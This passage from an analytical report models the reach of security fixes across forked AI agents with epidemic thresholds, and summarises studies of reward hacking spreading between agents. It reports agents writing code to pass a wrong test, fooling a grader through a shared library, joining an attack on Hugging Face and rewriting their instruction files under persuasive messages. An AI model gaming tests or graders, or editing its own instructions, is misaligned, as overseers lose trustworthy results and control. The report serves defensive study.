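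Averages can also make reach look too high. Suppose half of all forks have attentive maintainers but heavily changed code, with *n* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.3. The other half have inattentive maintainers and almost unchanged code, with *n* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.9. Only 27 per cent of forks in each half get a working fix, but multiplying the population averages of *n* and *c*, both 0.6, gives 36 per cent.

Correlation between misses matters even more over a series of fixes. If ten fixes each reach half of the copies and the misses are independent, only about one copy in 1,000 lacks all ten. If the same half is missed every time, 500 in 1,000 do, and an attacker could use any of the ten flaws against any of them. Measuring the reach of each fix separately would not reveal the difference, because each fix reaches half of the copies in both cases.

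Lefeuvre and colleagues found a similar concentration in the 41 popular forks whose code they read. The median fork had two suspected missing fixes, but the average was 4.8 because one fork had 100. A maintainer might reduce the number of open flaws more by contacting the owners of a few badly neglected forks than by sending the same warning to everyone.

### Copies that no longer have the flaw

The 1,000 copies include only affected ones, because including forks that have lost the flaw would distort the estimate of reach. Suppose 43 per cent of hard forks had lost it, a figure borrowed from the share of severe cases that Lefeuvre and colleagues dropped because of missing files. The 150 affected hard forks would then be what remained of about 263, and the whole population would number 1,113. Counting the 113 safe copies as unpatched would lower reach to 46 per cent, while counting them as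 patched would raise it to 57 per cent. In both cases, the fix would still reach 52 per cent of the affected copies.

Divergence can therefore make a population safer without improving reach. The number of affected copies without a fix, 483, is more useful for estimating total risk than either percentage.

### How much reach is enough

The value of reaching only some copies depends on how the flaw causes harm. In the simplest case, attackers break into copies one by one and the harm grows with the number of copies they can attack, so partial reach is worth having. Compulsory updates and a gate together would reduce the unpatched copies from 483 to 312. This would reduce the expected harm by about 35 per cent if all copies are equally valuable and equally likely to be attacked.

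Some harms require only one unpatched copy. If the fix stops an agent from helping people write malicious software, for example, an attacker could get around it by downloading an old version. Even if each of 1,000 copies independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the fix, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one didn't. Raising reach from 52 to 69 per cent therefore does very little to prevent this kind of harm. A change to the hosted model would help more, although the attacker could still switch to a local one.

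Some flaws spread by themselves, for example when a compromised agent sends malicious instructions to other agents. A fix for such a flaw can also protect unpatched copies, because the agents they interact with are less likely to pass those instructions on.

### The threshold for a flaw that spreads

Epidemiologists use *R*₀ for the average number of others that one case infects when everyone is vulnerable. If a share *q* of copies has a fix that fully protects them, and contacts are random, each compromised copy infects only

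(1 − *q*) × *R*₀

others on average. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, which means that *q* must be greater than

1 − 1/*R*₀

With *R*₀ = 3, the threshold is 67 per cent. At the original reach of 52 per cent, each compromised copy infects about 1.45 others, so an outbreak that starts with one copy produces about 41 new infections in the tenth round. Compulsory updates and the gate together raise reach to 69 per cent, though neither would be enough alone. Each compromised copy then infects 0.94 others, and an outbreak that starts with one copy compromises a total of about 16 copies on average before it ends.

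*AgentWorm* (2026) projects an *R*₀ between 2.0 and 4.2, depending on the model, for OpenClaw agents that each contact five others per cycle. This would put the threshold between 50 and 76 per cent.

Reducing contact between agents also lowers the threshold. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) expresses *R*₀ as the number of agents that a compromised agent passes its behaviour to, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts it. Halving the contacts would cut *R*₀ from 3 to 1.5 and the threshold from 67 to 33 per cent, so the original 52 per cent would be enough.

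Some of these contacts are accidental. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate test environments with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent. One could read a file from the other over a shared network. Turning off network access for the environment that read the file stopped this and still let it run programs locally. This is much easier than patching every agent, although a personal assistant that reads email can't give up network access entirely.

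### Clusters of unpatched copies

The threshold assumes that every copy is equally likely to meet every other. This assumption fails when identical copies of a fork talk mostly to each other, for example because one company runs them all on its internal network.

About 94 of the self-modifying copies in the original population lack the fix. If the self-modifying copies contact only each other and *R*₀ is 3, each compromised copy infects about 2.8 others, so patching every other group wouldn't stop an outbreak among them.

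Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, give a formula for less extreme cases. They use *h* for the tendency of protected and unprotected individuals to stay among their own kind. At *h* = 0 they mix randomly, and at *h* = 1 they never meet. Applied to agents, the share of an unpatched copy's contacts that are also unpatched is 1 − *q* + *qh*. An outbreak shrinks if *R*₀ times this share is below 1, so the threshold becomes

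(1 − 1/*R*₀) / (1 − *h*)

With *R*₀ = 3 and *h* = 0.2, the share of copies that must be patched rises from 67 to 83 per cent. The 69 per cent reached with both remedies would then be too low, and each compromised copy would infect about 1.35 others. Once *h* reaches one third, only patching every copy can guarantee that an outbreak dies out.

*Clustering of susceptible individuals within households can drive measles outbreaks* gives measles an *R*₀ of 12 to 18, which implies a herd immunity threshold of 92 to 94 per cent and explains the usual vaccination target of 95 per cent. *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles* explains that outbreaks still occur in countries above that target because people who decide against vaccination often belong to the same social groups. *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* recommends that countries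 with high vaccination rates concentrate on local targets. For agents, that would mean measuring reach separately for each fork and each large operator.

For a population with several types of agent, Wu and colleagues use a matrix listing how many agents of each type one compromised agent of each type would infect. *R*₀ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which an outbreak grows each round once the mix of affected types has settled. *R*₀ is never lower than the rate of spread within any single type, so one badly protected fork can keep an outbreak going even if the average across all forks looks safe.

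### Agents with very many contacts

A few highly connected agents, or *hubs*, can also make the average misleading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that in some networks with hubs, the contact rate needed for an epidemic falls towards zero. It also warns that one weakness can affect every agent that uses the same model, so separate codebases offer limited protection.

Suppose 990 agents have two contacts each and ten have 200 each. The average is only about four. But an agent with many contacts is more likely both to be infected and to infect others. In a random network where every contact transmits the flaw, Hiraoka and colleagues' formula is

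*R*₀ = ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ − 1

where *k* is an agent's number of contacts and the brackets mean an average. Here it gives an *R*₀ of about 100. A fix that reached agents at random would need to cover 99 per cent of them.

Patching only the ten hubs would work just as well. Each remaining agent would have at most one contact left to infect, and about half of those contacts would be patched hubs, so an outbreak would die out. In this extreme example, reaching 1 per cent of agents is enough, provided they are the hubs. For OpenClaw, the obvious agents to patch first are those that post to large shared channels and those that write to a common skill library.

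### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best evidence on whether ordinary agent behaviour spreads this way comes from experiments on cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong. Agents could honestly fail that test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

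Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat but left the rejected cheats in the record, and 34 per cent of the agents who saw one still cheated. This suggests that catching a bad behaviour isn't enough to stop it spreading if other agents can still read how it worked.

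Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters reached 30 per cent three rounds after the first count.

*R*₀ is probably lower than the 2.6 obtained by multiplying six neighbours by 44 per cent, because some agents had several cheating neighbours. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, growing by a factor of about 1.4 per round. Some of the cheating also had other causes. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, too few to account for the first 11 per cent, and in a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

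Cheating spread slightly less in Vaid's clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, than in random networks (26 per cent against 34 per cent), but the experiment was too small to establish the difference. The result is compatible with Hiraoka and colleagues' result on the danger of clusters, which concerns networks that cluster the unprotected together. Vaid's networks clustered all agents, which makes an outbreak keep returning to the same ones.

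### How much depends on the model and the task

Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But it would be risky to conclude that agents with a Claude model are immune. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents code from a model trained to cheat in a different way. Claude Opus 4.7 copied that cheat in up to 85 per cent of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

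Hu and colleagues also derived a measure similar to *R*₀ for a chain in which each agent learns from earlier submissions that passed the tests:

*R* = *k* × *θ* / *u*₀

Here *k* is the number of submissions an agent sees, *θ* is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u*₀ is its chance of solving the task when none of them is. Cheating grows from a small share if *R* is above 1. With invented values of *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, *R* is 1.25 for a hard task that agents solve 40 per cent of the time, but 0.63 for one they solve 80 per cent of the time, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats on easier tasks. Cheating could therefore spread through a population that looks safe in everyday work when its agents get a hard task.

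Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between starting and joining harmful behaviour when they tested four models in 20 scenarios. The models took the prohibited action in 0 to 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of cases where they had to continue the work of another agent that was about to take it. Testing agents alone would miss most of this risk. However, Wu and colleagues wrote the unfinished work into the models' history themselves and measured only one step, so the results don't show that the behaviour would spread between agents.

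### Spread without a planted cheat

Cheating has also spread without researchers planting it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents shared 71 mathematics problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The method spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 as solved.

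Evidence from the summer's real incidents is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation that found about 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those agents may have been unusually easy to persuade. If so, the share that joined the attack would overstate how easily the behaviour spreads.

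In these cases, behaviour passes between agents as text or examples, so it can also spread from OpenClaw to a reimplementation. A code patch may do nothing to stop it. The fix could instead be a warning, a better grader or a change to the model.

### Warnings as a fix

A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to the messages developed in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which persuade agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. In one test, coding agents began planning software to translate whale sounds. The researchers estimate that such an idea spreads if an agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of passing it on at each meeting. If *p* is 16 per cent, seven meetings are enough. The researchers consider the present risk real but limited.

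Such a warning would be easy to port, but it needs the same protection from editing as any other fix. In some of the tests, the ideas persisted because they led agents to rewrite SOUL.md, the kind of file where an owner might put the warning.

A fix's effect also depends on its timing. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without them. In a separate team experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat hadn't been marked as accepted in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it had. OpenClaw's automatic updater waits six hours before it starts installing a new version. The exploit in the DeepMind simulation needed less than half an hour, so cutting off the shared library would probably do more good against something that fast than sending every agent a fix.
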